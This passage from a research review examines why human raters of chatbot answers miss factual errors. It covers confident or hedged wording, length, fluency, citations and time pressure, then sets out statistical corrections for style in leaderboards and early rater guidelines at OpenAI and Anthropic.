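In their statistical analysis, confident wording reduced the odds that someone reported an error by 39%. If the reduction were the same for every explanation, false alarms would fall from 15.5% to about 10%, and people would catch about 58% of planted contradictions instead of 69%. That would be a change in response bias, not sensitivity. However, the effect was largest for missing steps in the argument, which were already the hardest errors to spot, so confident wording may also have reduced sensitivity to those errors.

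Confident wording did not make people agree more with the model's moral judgment or say they trusted it more. A developer who asked only for an overall opinion would have seen no effect of tone, even though fewer people reported errors.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, people had to judge an argument from what was on the screen. The 404 participants in *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) could consult any source. They were also paid workers from Mechanical Turk, but they acted as people using a search engine, not as raters. Each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw an AI answer to each question, and half of those answers were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". The researchers placed these hedges at random, so they gave no information about whether an answer was right.

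| | No hedges | First-person hedges on half the answers | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 58.4% |
| Final answer was correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 74.2% |

Because exactly half of the AI answers were right, these two rates are enough to estimate how often people accepted right and wrong answers. Without hedges, people accepted about 95% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones. With hedges, they accepted about 98% and 52%. These estimates are approximate because the published percentages come from a statistical model, but they agree with Kim and colleagues' exploratory finding that the improvement came from fewer people accepting wrong answers. If so, the hedges helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than only making them more suspicious of every answer.

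People in the group that saw hedges searched the internet for 34.1% of the questions with hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. But they were about equally accurate on both, at 75.7% and 73.6%. Seeing hedges on some answers may have made people more careful with all of them. Kim and colleagues found weaker effects for impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like", and the differences from people who saw no hedges were not statistically significant.

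### When people decide to look something up

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined when people choose to check an AI's answer. In a trivia game about little-known capital cities, 25 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, saw only how the AI's answer began, for example "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up later. They relied on confident openings nearly 90% of the time and chose to look up about 90% of the hedged ones. They also relied nearly 90% of the time on plain statements such as "The answer is", which don't emphasise certainty.

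This seems to conflict with the results of Park and colleagues, who found that neutral wording was closer in effect to hedged than to confident wording. The results may differ because Park and colleagues' neutral explanations used words such as "likely" and "suggests", while Zhou and colleagues' plain statements did not. An ordinary chatbot answer that gives a date or a name is probably closer to the plain statements.

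Zhou and colleagues then showed new groups of 25 players whole answers and told them after each round whether they had chosen well. When the AI was confident only about correct answers, players made the right choice 97% of the time. In another group, the AI gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds, and players relied on those answers 73% of the time despite the feedback. In later rounds, when confidence and accuracy matched again, these players chose correctly only 86% of the time. Players who had instead seen five hesitant but correct answers recovered to 98%. The study left out the worst-performing fifth of players, so people in general may do worse.

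Models could help raters catch errors by hedging when they are likely to be wrong, but hedging on correct statements can lead people to reject them. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), an AI partner hedged when it calculated that its uncertainty was high. It flagged 29 wrong statements and 13 correct ones. People's acceptance of the flagged wrong statements fell from 57% to 41%, a difference that could be due to chance, while their acceptance of the flagged correct statements fell from 87% to 49%. If raters react the same way, any reduction in missed errors would come with more false alarms.

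Raters may be harder to sway than the people in these experiments, since finding mistakes is part of their job. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), many participants often checked AI answers to medical questions even when the interface gave no sign of uncertainty, because they knew that AI makes mistakes. The serious topic and prominent checking tools may have encouraged them. Others trusted the AI. Raters also know that AI makes mistakes, but the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study earned a fixed amount per pair, so each search reduced their hourly pay.

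### Confidence in preference ratings

Many raters give only an overall score or choose the better of two answers. Hosking and colleagues found that overall quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive an answer sounded and 0.53 with its complexity. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, because good answers may sound more assured. The wording of the question may also have strengthened the link, since raters judged how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and an answer can be persuasive because it is good.

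Zhou and colleagues examined raters' choices in four datasets that developers had used to train a reward model, including comparisons published by OpenAI and Anthropic. Expressions of certainty were slightly more common in the rejected texts (2.95%) than in the chosen ones (2.72%), although the researchers had expected raters to favour confident language. Hedges were also more common in rejected texts (5.02% against 4.47%). In paired comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than texts with expressions of certainty. Raters therefore seem to penalise doubt more than they reward certainty.

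The differences are small, and the comparison did not hold the content of the texts constant. Raters may mark down a hedged answer because it is vague or doesn't answer the question. But if they penalise the hedge itself, they will sometimes prefer an unhedged wrong answer to one that correctly warns the reader to check it.

Hosking and colleagues also found signs that training on human ratings makes models sound more assertive. Meta's Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. Cohere's Command 52B sounded the least assertive for its quality, so an answer can score well without sounding as sure. Cohere had also trained Command on preference scores, but with a different method. Hosking and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because the models differ in many other ways, and they suggest repeating the comparison with models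 built on the same base model.

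## How fluent, long and well-formatted answers lower error detection

Fluency, length and formatting can discourage a rater from checking an answer even when it doesn't sound confident. Text that is easy to read can feel true. A longer answer contains more claims to check without giving the rater more time. Headings, citations and technical terms can make an answer look well researched, and perfect spelling and grammar leave no clumsy sentences to raise suspicion.

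### Text that reads smoothly

Psychologists call the ease of taking in a statement "processing fluency", and they have found that people tend to treat it as a sign of truth. This makes some sense, because familiar facts are easy to read and mostly true. It works badly with chatbot answers, which read smoothly whether they are right or wrong.

There is little direct evidence that processing fluency affects raters. If it did, raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiment should have missed more errors in simple language than in complex language, but the difference was too small to mean much. Two effects may have cancelled out if raters trusted simple words because they felt true and technical words because they sounded expert.

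Research on machine translation suggests that people rely heavily on surface mistakes to warn them of errors. In 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". In *Fluency Over Adequacy*, Martindale and Carpuat (2018) compared people's reactions to smooth mistranslations like this one and to clumsy translations that keep the meaning. They showed 89 people in the United States five machine translations of news passages and asked how much they trusted the system after each. Only the fourth translation differed between groups: 29 people saw a good translation, 32 saw a clumsy one, and 28 saw one that was smooth but wrong.

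The clumsy translation lowered average trust in the system from 3.50 to 2.31. The smooth mistranslation lowered it by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. Participants then saw a human translation of the same passage, which should have revealed the mistake, but trust in the smooth mistranslation didn't fall (3.00 before and 3.11 after).

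This was a small pilot with one example of each kind of error. Martindale and Carpuat did not check whether people understood the human translation, so some may never have realised that the machine translation had misled them. Some of the loss of trust after the clumsy translation was also justified, since half of the people who had understood all the good translations misunderstood it. But raters of chatbot answers have a harder task than these participants, because they usually have no correct version to compare with and rarely see a clumsy sentence.

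### Programmers who could run the code

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) tested people who could check what they read. They put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then used the model GPT-3.5. They labeled 52% of its answers as containing incorrect information.

Twelve programmers, eleven of them students, then judged ChatGPT's answers alongside human answers to a sample of eight questions. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight wrongly. The programmers could search the web, read documentation and run code, but could not look at Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT the same question. Each had 20 minutes and got through about five questions, or roughly four minutes for each pair of answers and its questionnaire.

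The programmers failed to recognise wrong answers 39% of the time. They judged 56 pairs, so this figure probably comes from about 35 judgements of wrong ChatGPT answers, and the true rate could plausibly be between about 25% and 55%. They couldn't quickly verify many of the errors they overlooked, because that meant running the code or reading long documentation.

Kabir and colleagues asked the twelve participants what had misled them. Seven mentioned ChatGPT's logical explanations and its thorough, easy-to-read solutions. Six mentioned their own lack of expertise, although the researchers found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and overlooked errors. People don't always know why they missed an error, and nobody compared polished and plain versions of the same answer. The 39% miss rate is for well-written answers under a time limit, and it's unclear how much of it the writing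 caused.

Overall, the programmers preferred the human answers 65% of the time and rated them as more correct. Of the ChatGPT answers they did prefer, 77% were wrong, compared with 63% of the ChatGPT answers in the sample, a difference that could be due to chance. This suggests that when these programmers preferred a ChatGPT answer, their preference was no sign that it was correct.

### More claims in the same time

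Suppose a rater has ten minutes and needs one minute to check each claim. The rater can check everything in an answer with 8 claims but only half of an answer with 20. If each answer contains one false claim and the rater picks claims to check at random, the rater will always find the error in the short answer but only half the time in the long one. In the search model, padding an answer with true claims lowers *k* for the errors it contains.

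Long answers may also contain more errors. If one claim in ten is false, the short answer, with 8 claims, has 0.8 errors on average, and the long one, with 20 claims, has 2. The rater finds an average of 0.8 errors in the short answer and 1 in the long one. The two therefore look about equally accurate, although the long answer has two and a half times as many errors.

The effect is smaller when the rater only has to approve or reject the whole answer, because finding one error is enough to reject it. With the same numbers, the rater would approve about 26% of the long answers that contain an error, and none of the short ones. These figures leave out reading time, which would make errors in the long answers even harder to catch.

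In Kabir and colleagues' sample, ChatGPT's answers averaged 266 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 214 for the human answers. The researchers judged that 77% of ChatGPT's answers contained redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material, such as definitions nobody had asked for. Raters have to read this material before they can tell that it's unimportant.

Length can also influence people who don't check anything. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 crowdworkers to estimate the chance that a language model's answers were right. Different people saw the same answer with a long explanation, a short one, or none. Typical long explanations were 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and typical short ones were 24 to 34. The longer the explanation, the more confident people were that the answer was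 correct.

Long explanations did not make people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical analysis favoured there being no real difference.

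Long explanations therefore changed response bias and left sensitivity about the same. But sensitivity had almost no room to fall, because people were already close to guessing. Most of them didn't know enough to answer the harder questions, some of which were at the level of professional exams, and the researchers told people who got trivia questions not to look anything up. The experiment shows that longer explanations make people more likely to believe answers they can't check, but not how length affects raters who use a search engine.

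### Preferring a long answer and missing its errors

Raters who prefer long answers may overlook the errors in them, or may see the errors and choose the longer answer anyway. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) collected data that help distinguish these possibilities. They used GPT-4 to write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, then edited the results by hand. Half of the versions were about 100 words long and half were about 50. Some had no errors, some had minor or major factual errors, and some had spelling or grammar mistakes.

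The researchers had 377 crowdworkers compare the versions in pairs, 5,280 comparisons in all. A group of 20 people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged 200 of the same comparisons. The researchers turned the votes into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which the gap between two ratings gives the share of games each side should win. Converting the published ratings back into shares, with a tie as half a win, gives:

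| Comparison | First answer's share, crowdworkers | First answer's share, experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long correct against short correct | 67% | 68% |
| Long correct against long with major factual errors | 59% | 83% |
| Long with major factual errors against short correct | 58% | 31% |
| Long with major factual errors against long ungrammatical | 51% | 22% |

The major errors were obvious. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. Yet crowdworkers penalised several such errors less than they penalised a correct answer for being short. The experts liked long answers just as much as the crowdworkers did but penalised the errors far more heavily, so a preference for long answers doesn't have to stop raters from noticing errors.

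Careless clicking can't fully explain the crowdworkers' results, since random votes would also have weakened their preference for longer answers. The experts' figures are rough, because some of their ratings come from as few as 28 comparisons. Wu and Aji report that answers with factual errors did better than ungrammatical ones, but crowdworkers rated the two almost equally, and experts strongly preferred the accurate but ungrammatical answers.

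The crowdworkers seem to have missed the errors rather than noticed them and not cared. When Wu and Aji ran a second round in which people judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately, crowdworkers still gave short correct answers an accuracy rating of 963 and short answers with major errors 955. They also rated long correct answers as more accurate than short correct ones (1056 against 963). Either length made an answer seem more accurate, or people counted completeness as part of accuracy.

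Wu and Aji also used GPT-4 as a judge. In its written reasons, however, GPT-4 sometimes pointed out errors in a long answer but gave them so little weight that it still preferred that answer to a short correct one.

Single minor errors, such as an invented name or a wrong number, made little difference to either group's choices. A long correct answer beat a long answer with one minor error only 52% of the time among crowdworkers and 54% among experts. Current models' mistakes are probably more like these than like Floga, and they are also rarer. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study were more likely to see a wrong ChatGPT answer than a right one, while a rater who has found no errors in the last twenty answers may stop expecting any. Either change could push miss rates above those of 2023, but this is an inference, because the larger studies of 2025 and 2026 have mostly measured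 preference or trust.

### Reasons to prefer a longer answer

Many long answers are better than short ones because they cover more of the question, give reasons, and mention exceptions, and raters are right to reward this.

Public voting sites offer some evidence that people value length less when the question doesn't call for it. On Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) added a section for models that search the web and collected about 12,000 votes. They fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to the votes, with an extra term for the difference in length between the two answers. Longer answers tended to win, with a coefficient of 0.334 overall but only 0.156 for simple factual questions.

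Specialists may prefer longer answers because they contain more information. *SciArena* (2025) describes a platform where researchers compare answers to scientific questions. The length coefficient there is 0.141, compared with 0.25 on Chatbot Arena. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the *SciArena* comparisons, accounting for each answer's citations and how much content it had that the other answer lacked. Longer answers then had no significant advantage, but answers with more content that the other lacked did.

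Extra detail can also make an error easier to catch. The answer about the Eiffel Tower gave both dates, so a rater could catch the mistake by subtracting, without having to look the dates up. An instruction to keep answers short could remove the sentence that would have exposed the mistake.

### Citations and headings as apparent evidence

A citation saves a rater time finding a source, but only if the rater opens it. A rater who only notices the citation learns much less, because a model can invent a source or cite a real one that doesn't support the claim.

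Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to check the citations in about 800 conversations from their site. Answers with more citations that supported their claims tended to win votes, with a coefficient of 0.285. Answers with more irrelevant citations also tended to win votes, with a nearly equal coefficient of 0.273. Voters may have counted citations without reading them, although answers with many citations could also have been better in other ways.

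Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people a chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations raised trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), a randomised experiment on a representative sample of the US population, found that links and citations raised trust even when they were wrong or invented.

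In Ding and colleagues' experiment, participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. They may have found that the sources didn't support the answers, or they may have opened them because they were already suspicious. Both experiments measured trust, and a rater can trust an answer more and still find the error in it. But *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports three rounds of evaluating several models and concludes that fluent language and citation practices can hide factual errors from human evaluators.

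People who know the literature and can open the sources seem harder to impress with citations. In the *SciArena* data, Hou and colleagues found that each standard deviation increase in the number of citations lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points, while a wider variety of sources raised it by 1.8 points. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons, judges with PhDs penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

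Some groups of scientific users are less discerning. *OmniScientist* (2025), which proposes a shared platform for human and AI scientists, reports that answers with more citations consistently scored higher on the platform, even when they barely discussed the cited works. Answers that chose fewer, more important works and interpreted them often scored lower. The findings may differ partly because Hou and colleagues separated the effect of citations from that of length and content.

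In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang found that length was linked with votes on the general site far more strongly than headings, bold type or bullet points were. Arena, the organisation behind the site, later found that very cheerful answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Both analyses measured preferences and did not count errors. A heading might make a rater skim a section that looks well organised, or it might help the rater find the claims worth checking.

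### Correcting votes for length and style

Developers and researchers who rank models can correct for style statistically. In 2024, Li and colleagues did this for Chatbot Arena by adding style to the Bradley–Terry formula. With length as the only style feature, the chance that model A beats model B becomes

1 / (1 + e^−(*β*_A − *β*_B + *γz*)),

where *β*_A and *β*_B are the strengths of the two models, *z* is the difference in length divided by the combined length of the two answers, and *γ* is the advantage that length brings. Dividing by the combined length means that 20 extra tokens count for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens and for almost nothing between answers of 500 and 520.

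The regression can separate *γ* from the models' strengths because the same model doesn't always write the longer answer. If many models win more often when their answers are longer, the regression attributes the extra wins to length.

Suppose model A writes 300 tokens and model B writes 200, so *z* is 0.2, and A wins 60% of the votes. The terms inside the brackets then add up to about 0.41. If *γ* is 1.5, a value invented for this example, length contributes 0.30 and the models' strengths contribute 0.11. At equal length, A would win about 53% of the time.

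The correction moved two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, below most of the leading models of the time, and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes similar controls on the company's own leaderboard for length, formatting and the time an answer takes to load.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) applies the same idea to an LLM judge that compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, the method fits a regression that predicts the judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length. It then estimates how often the model would win if the lengths were equal. The correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.93 to 0.98. Closer agreement with human voters is useful, but those voters can also miss errors.

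Both methods risk giving a model too little credit. Li and colleagues acknowledge that length may correlate with quality. For example, a model that explains its reasoning step by step may write longer answers and get more of them right. A regression that doesn't measure quality directly will attribute some of that advantage to length.

Unnoticed errors are a different problem because they don't affect the votes. Suppose model A gets a fact wrong in 30 of 100 answers and model B in 10, and raters notice none of these errors. If the answers are otherwise equally good, each model wins half the votes. If A's answers are also longer, A might win 60%, and a perfect correction for length would bring it back to 50%. A should rank below B because it makes more errors, but nothing in the data would lower its score further.

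The correction also subtracts the same amount from a long accurate answer as from a long inaccurate one, so it can't change which of the two scores higher. A regression could include a term for factual errors, but someone would have to find the errors first.

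## Whether hurried raters rely more on style

Raters working under a time limit also read long, confidently worded answers. If the effects of haste and style add together, a confident tone makes raters miss the same number of extra errors at five minutes as at thirty. But tone might have a larger effect when time is short, in which case giving raters more time would also reduce the harm done by tone.

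### What haste could do to the pull of style

The usual argument that hurried raters rely more on style comes from two theories of persuasion from the 1980s, Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model and Chaiken's heuristic–systematic model. Both are dual-process theories, which distinguish slow examination of what a message claims from quick judgment by cues, such as how expert the speaker seems or how many arguments there are. People examine the content when they have a reason to and are able to. A time limit makes them less able, so they should rely more on cues. In Chaiken's model, people can do both at once, so even a careful reader may be influenced by cues.

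Haste might instead just make judgments noisier. Suppose unhurried raters miss 30% of the errors in plain answers and 40% in assertive ones. If hurrying turns one verdict in five into a coin toss, they miss 34% and 42%. They miss more errors in both kinds of answer, but the gap due to tone narrows from ten percentage points to eight.

The earlier search model for time limits gives a less obvious result. Suppose raters delay checking assertive claims, so *k*, the chance of finding an error each minute, is 0.05 for a plain answer and 0.03 for an assertive one.

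| Minutes | Missed, plain wording | Missed, assertive wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | 86% | 8 points |
| 20 | 37% | 55% | 18 points |
| 60 | 5% | 17% | 12 points |

Raters find few errors in either version at five minutes, and most of them in both at sixty. Tone does the most harm at time limits in between. If tone works mainly by steering what people look up, cutting the limit from twenty minutes to five could weaken tone's effect while making the ratings much worse.

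Style can also sway people who take their time. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on a model's predictions when these came with an explanation. An exploratory analysis found that much of the increase was on wrong predictions. People did not appear to be skimming, since they took longest to respond to the most persuasive explanations.

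### Hurried judgments of news headlines

Misinformation researchers have tested how time pressure affects judgments of truth, though not with AI answers. In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) showed 760 Americans 32 headlines in the format of a Facebook post, half of them false. About half the participants had six seconds to judge each headline, and the rest had no limit. The hurried group got 69.6% right and the others 72.7%. For headlines that people didn't recognise, sensitivity (how well they told true from false) was 1.17 with the time limit and 1.44 without it. Both groups leaned towards calling headlines false, and the time limit had no clear effect on that tendency.

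People can miss more errors under a time limit even when their response bias doesn't change. The published estimates imply that people accepted about 13% of typical unfamiliar false headlines without a time limit and 18% with one. They wrongly rejected about 37% of the true ones without a limit and 40% with one. The time limit increased both kinds of mistake, as the noise account predicts.

Sultan and colleagues also measured two cues that time pressure could have strengthened. People were much more willing to believe a headline they thought they had seen before, but this effect was slightly weaker in the hurried group. They were also more willing to believe headlines that suited their politics, to the same degree in both groups. These results count against the idea that haste strengthens every cue. They are not decisive, because people reported familiarity themselves, after judging the headline,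 and because the time limit was mild. In a pilot without a limit, the median response took 6.9 seconds.

*Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) put participants under more pressure. They had seven seconds to judge a headline while remembering a pattern of five dots, then saw the same headline again and could reconsider it for as long as they liked. With time to think, they believed false headlines less but true ones about as much as before. Based on the published coefficients, the odds of accepting a false headline fell by about a third. Here haste does seem to make people more likely to approve statements, at least false ones.

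Bago and colleagues also compared the quick answers with those of a separate group who answered once, without a time limit. The hurried people were more likely to accept false headlines but less likely to accept true ones that clashed with their politics, so hurrying did not make them more accepting in general. Among the people who answered twice, politically agreeable headlines had the same advantage in the quick answers as in the considered ones. Because of the memory task, we can't tell how much of the harm came from the time limit.

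In a more recent experiment, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) sent news items to 110 people's phones three times a day for two weeks (*AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*). Some items were genuine, some were paraphrases, and others contained false information added by GPT-4. In half the conditions, people had only seven seconds to read each item, but everyone had unlimited time to rate its accuracy from 1 to 5. The reading limit raised the average rating of false items by 0.22 and did not significantly change the ratings of true ones.

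That resembles the result of Bago and colleagues, but the spread of the ratings suggests something more like doubt. Hurried readers rated fewer false items "extremely unlikely" and fewer true items "extremely likely". On a rating form without a "not sure" option, unsure raters would probably approve.

In all three experiments, hurried people were worse at telling true statements from false ones. The results differ on whether haste also makes people more likely to accept a statement as true. None of the experiments presented the same statement at different lengths or levels of confidence. The two cues that researchers measured did not have a stronger effect under time pressure.

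### Hurried people with an AI's advice

Research on AI advice gives dual-process theories more support. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying a list of logical rules. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some people saw the recommendation before answering, while others answered first and could change their answer after seeing it.

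In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked on puzzles for twenty minutes. Some saw one clock counting down the session and another showing a suggested time of 60 seconds per puzzle. Choosing the best medicine earned full credit, and choosing the second-best earned half.

| | No clocks | Clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Score without AI | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Score, advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Flawed advice followed, advice first | 41% | 59% |
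| Score, own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Flawed advice followed, own answer first | 36% | 44% |

When people saw the advice before answering, time pressure led them to follow 18 percentage points more of the wrong or second-best recommendations. When they answered first, the increase was smaller and uncertain. In an earlier experiment with 159 people, the share followed rose only from 51% to 56% when the advice came first, which could be due to chance. But those people alternated between timed and untimed blocks, and once they had learned to hurry, they kept hurrying in the untimed ones.

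Relying on the AI was a sensible way to save time, since its advice was usually right. Time limits lowered people's scores by 15 points without the AI, but by only 3 points when its advice was shown first. A rater who sees mostly correct answers has a similar reason to approve them, but developers pay raters to find the incorrect ones.

*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) reports what looks like the opposite. Participants gave an initial answer, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final decision. They followed the AI more often when they had longer to make the final decision. The effect of having longer for the initial answer depended on the task.

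The two results fit together if hurried people mostly keep whichever answer came first, whether it was their own or the AI's. Raters normally start from the AI's answer. If this explanation is right, asking them to work out their own answer before reading the AI's should help most when time is short, though on a long task they may not have time to do both.

Time pressure can also make specialists rely more on AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts assessed half the images under time pressure. In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, a wrong AI figure led an expert to change a judgement that had been correct. These reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, but the experts relied more on the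 AI and made larger errors when it misled them, so counting only the reversals would miss the harm. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

The people in these experiments gave more weight to the AI's recommendations, but the experiments didn't vary how confidently the AI worded them. People might have followed hesitant recommendations just as readily. The results make it more plausible that hurried raters approve too many answers, but they don't show whether those raters are especially likely to approve assertive ones.

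### How closely these people resemble raters

A headline makes only one or two claims, and a six-second limit reduces the time for reading and thinking about them, since nobody can look anything up that quickly. A rater with five minutes mostly loses the chance to search. The headline experiments most resemble the moment when a rater decides whether a sentence seems doubtful enough to check, and they don't cover the checking itself.

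Sultan and colleagues paid participants £0.05 for each headline they judged correctly and nothing for a headline if they ran out of time, whereas a rater on a fixed fee per task may earn more by approving quickly. Politics also influences judgments of news, but probably doesn't influence judgments of a recipe or a spreadsheet formula in the same way.

The alien puzzles are closer to rating in one respect, because people saw an AI's answer and could test it by doing the work themselves. But everything they needed was on the screen, and their task was to solve the puzzle rather than judge the answer. Raters may be more suspicious from the start because judging is their job. The pathologists are professionally trained, like hired experts, but they were estimating a quantity by eye, and a small error in such an estimate is much harder to notice than a false date.

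### An experiment that would decide it

No published experiment appears to have varied both the time limit and the tone or length of the same AI answers. Park and colleagues varied the tone of flawed explanations but let readers set their own pace. Detection rates stayed stable when they excluded the fastest responses, but the speeds people choose are weak evidence about the effects of time limits.

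The missing experiment would use a set of wrong answers, each written in both plain and assertive wording, with the same claims and about the same length. Raters would judge them under a short or a long time limit, perhaps five minutes and thirty. The experiment would measure the interaction, which is how much higher the miss rate is for assertive answers than for plain ones at the short limit, minus the same difference at the long limit. Dual-process theories predict a positive interaction, added noise would make it negative, and the search model allows either, depending on the limits.

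An interaction takes many judgments to measure because it combines the uncertainty of four miss rates. With *n* independent judgments in each cell and miss rates near 50%, each rate has a variance of about 0.25/*n*, so the standard error of the interaction is √(4 × 0.25/*n*), or 1/√*n*. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors. For a ten-point interaction, 0.10 = 2.8/√*n*, so *n* is about 780 and the whole experiment needs about 3,100 judgments. Detecting a ten-point effect of tone alone, averaged over both limits, would take a quarter as many. Park and colleagues had 800 judgments in total, enough to detect a ten-point effect of tone but too few for a ten-point interaction. A five-point interaction would need more than 12,000.

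Those figures assume that every judgment comes from a different person. Raters usually judge many answers, and a strict rater is strict about all of them. If each rater judges *m* answers in one cell and two verdicts by the same rater have a correlation of *ρ*, the required number of judgments grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With ten answers per rater and a correlation of 0.1, each cell needs almost 1,500 judgments, from about 150 people.

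Showing each rater both tones would cancel out some of these differences in strictness, as long as no rater saw the same answer twice. Each rater's time limit should stay fixed, because people in Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment kept hurrying after the clocks were removed. The experiment would also need correct answers in both tones, to separate sensitivity from response bias.

If raters miss most of the errors even in plain answers, as Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers did, assertive wording and short time limits can't raise the miss rate much. A pilot could select errors that unhurried raters catch more often than not. The researchers should also define in advance what it means for the two effects to "add up", because the result can depend on whether they compare percentages or odds. Suppose assertive wording raises the miss rate from 20% to 30% at the long limit and from 50%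 to 63% at the short limit. The increase is three percentage points larger at the short limit, which is an interaction in percentages, but there is no interaction in odds because the odds of a miss rise by the same factor, about 1.7, at both limits.

A record of what raters looked up would help explain the result. If hurried raters open fewer sources for assertive claims than for plain ones, tone is affecting how much they check. If they open just as many but still approve assertive answers more often, tone is affecting their verdicts directly.

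Length has to be tested differently, because a fixed time limit leaves less time per claim in a long answer. Raters who set their own pace partly make up for this. In the preference data analysed in *ResponseRank* (2025), annotators took longer over longer texts, with a median correlation of 0.47 for the same person's ratings. A fixed limit prevents that adjustment, so hurried raters could miss more errors in long answers even if length doesn't impress them. To separate these two explanations, a researcher could give one group the same number of minutes for every answer and another group the same number of minutes per claim. If the second group still missed more errors in the longer answers, having less time per claim could not be the whole reason.

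## What rater guidelines tell people to check

Even with plenty of time and a plainly worded answer, a rater may not report a false date if the guidelines rank accuracy below helpfulness or the form has no place to record the error. The guidelines also determine whether raters look for sources themselves, receive them with the answer, or work without them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked of early raters

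OpenAI gave the raters of InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT, different priorities for training and evaluation. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that raters put helpfulness above truthfulness when they produced the training data, so a rater who noticed a small factual error could follow the guideline and still rank the answer first. In the final evaluations, raters had to treat truthfulness and harmlessness as more important than helpfulness on most tasks. They could still prefer the less truthful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful, and not about something high-stakes, such as medical advice or a loan application.

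A published screenshot of the rating form shows an overall score from 1 to 7 and eight yes-or-no questions about sexual content, harmful advice, moral judgment and similar matters, but none about false statements. The questions changed during the project, and at other times raters also recorded made-up details in tasks such as summaries. But the reward model learned from raters' rankings, not from their responses to these questions. Raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and each pair of answers became a comparison, so a wrong answer ranked first out of nine could win eight comparisons.

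OpenAI selected these raters using four criteria, none of which was skill at finding factual errors. Three concerned sensitive content, and the fourth was agreement with the researchers' rankings of overall quality.

Anthropic gave its crowdworkers looser instructions. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) asked them to chat with a model and, at each turn, choose the more helpful and honest of two responses, largely by intuition. The researchers told them that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check many facts. Crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, which they could have found out by clicking. In about 44,000 of the roughly 162,000 comparisons, they were asked to pick the more harmful response, so a false but harmless statement hardly mattered.

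Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers agreed on which response was better about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The two groups may have disagreed about tone or usefulness, and in many pairs the responses may have been about equally good, so the other 37% doesn't measure how often crowdworkers missed errors.

A few months earlier, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI had trained WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could browse the web, save passages from the pages it opened, and cite them in its answers. They added the citations so that raters could judge accuracy without doing their own research, which the team considered difficult and subjective.

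A passage can still support a false claim. WebGPT chose its own passages, so a rater who read only those would not see a better source that contradicted them. Nakano and colleagues told raters to look for trustworthy references, which helps them catch an unreliable website but not a one-sided selection from reliable ones.

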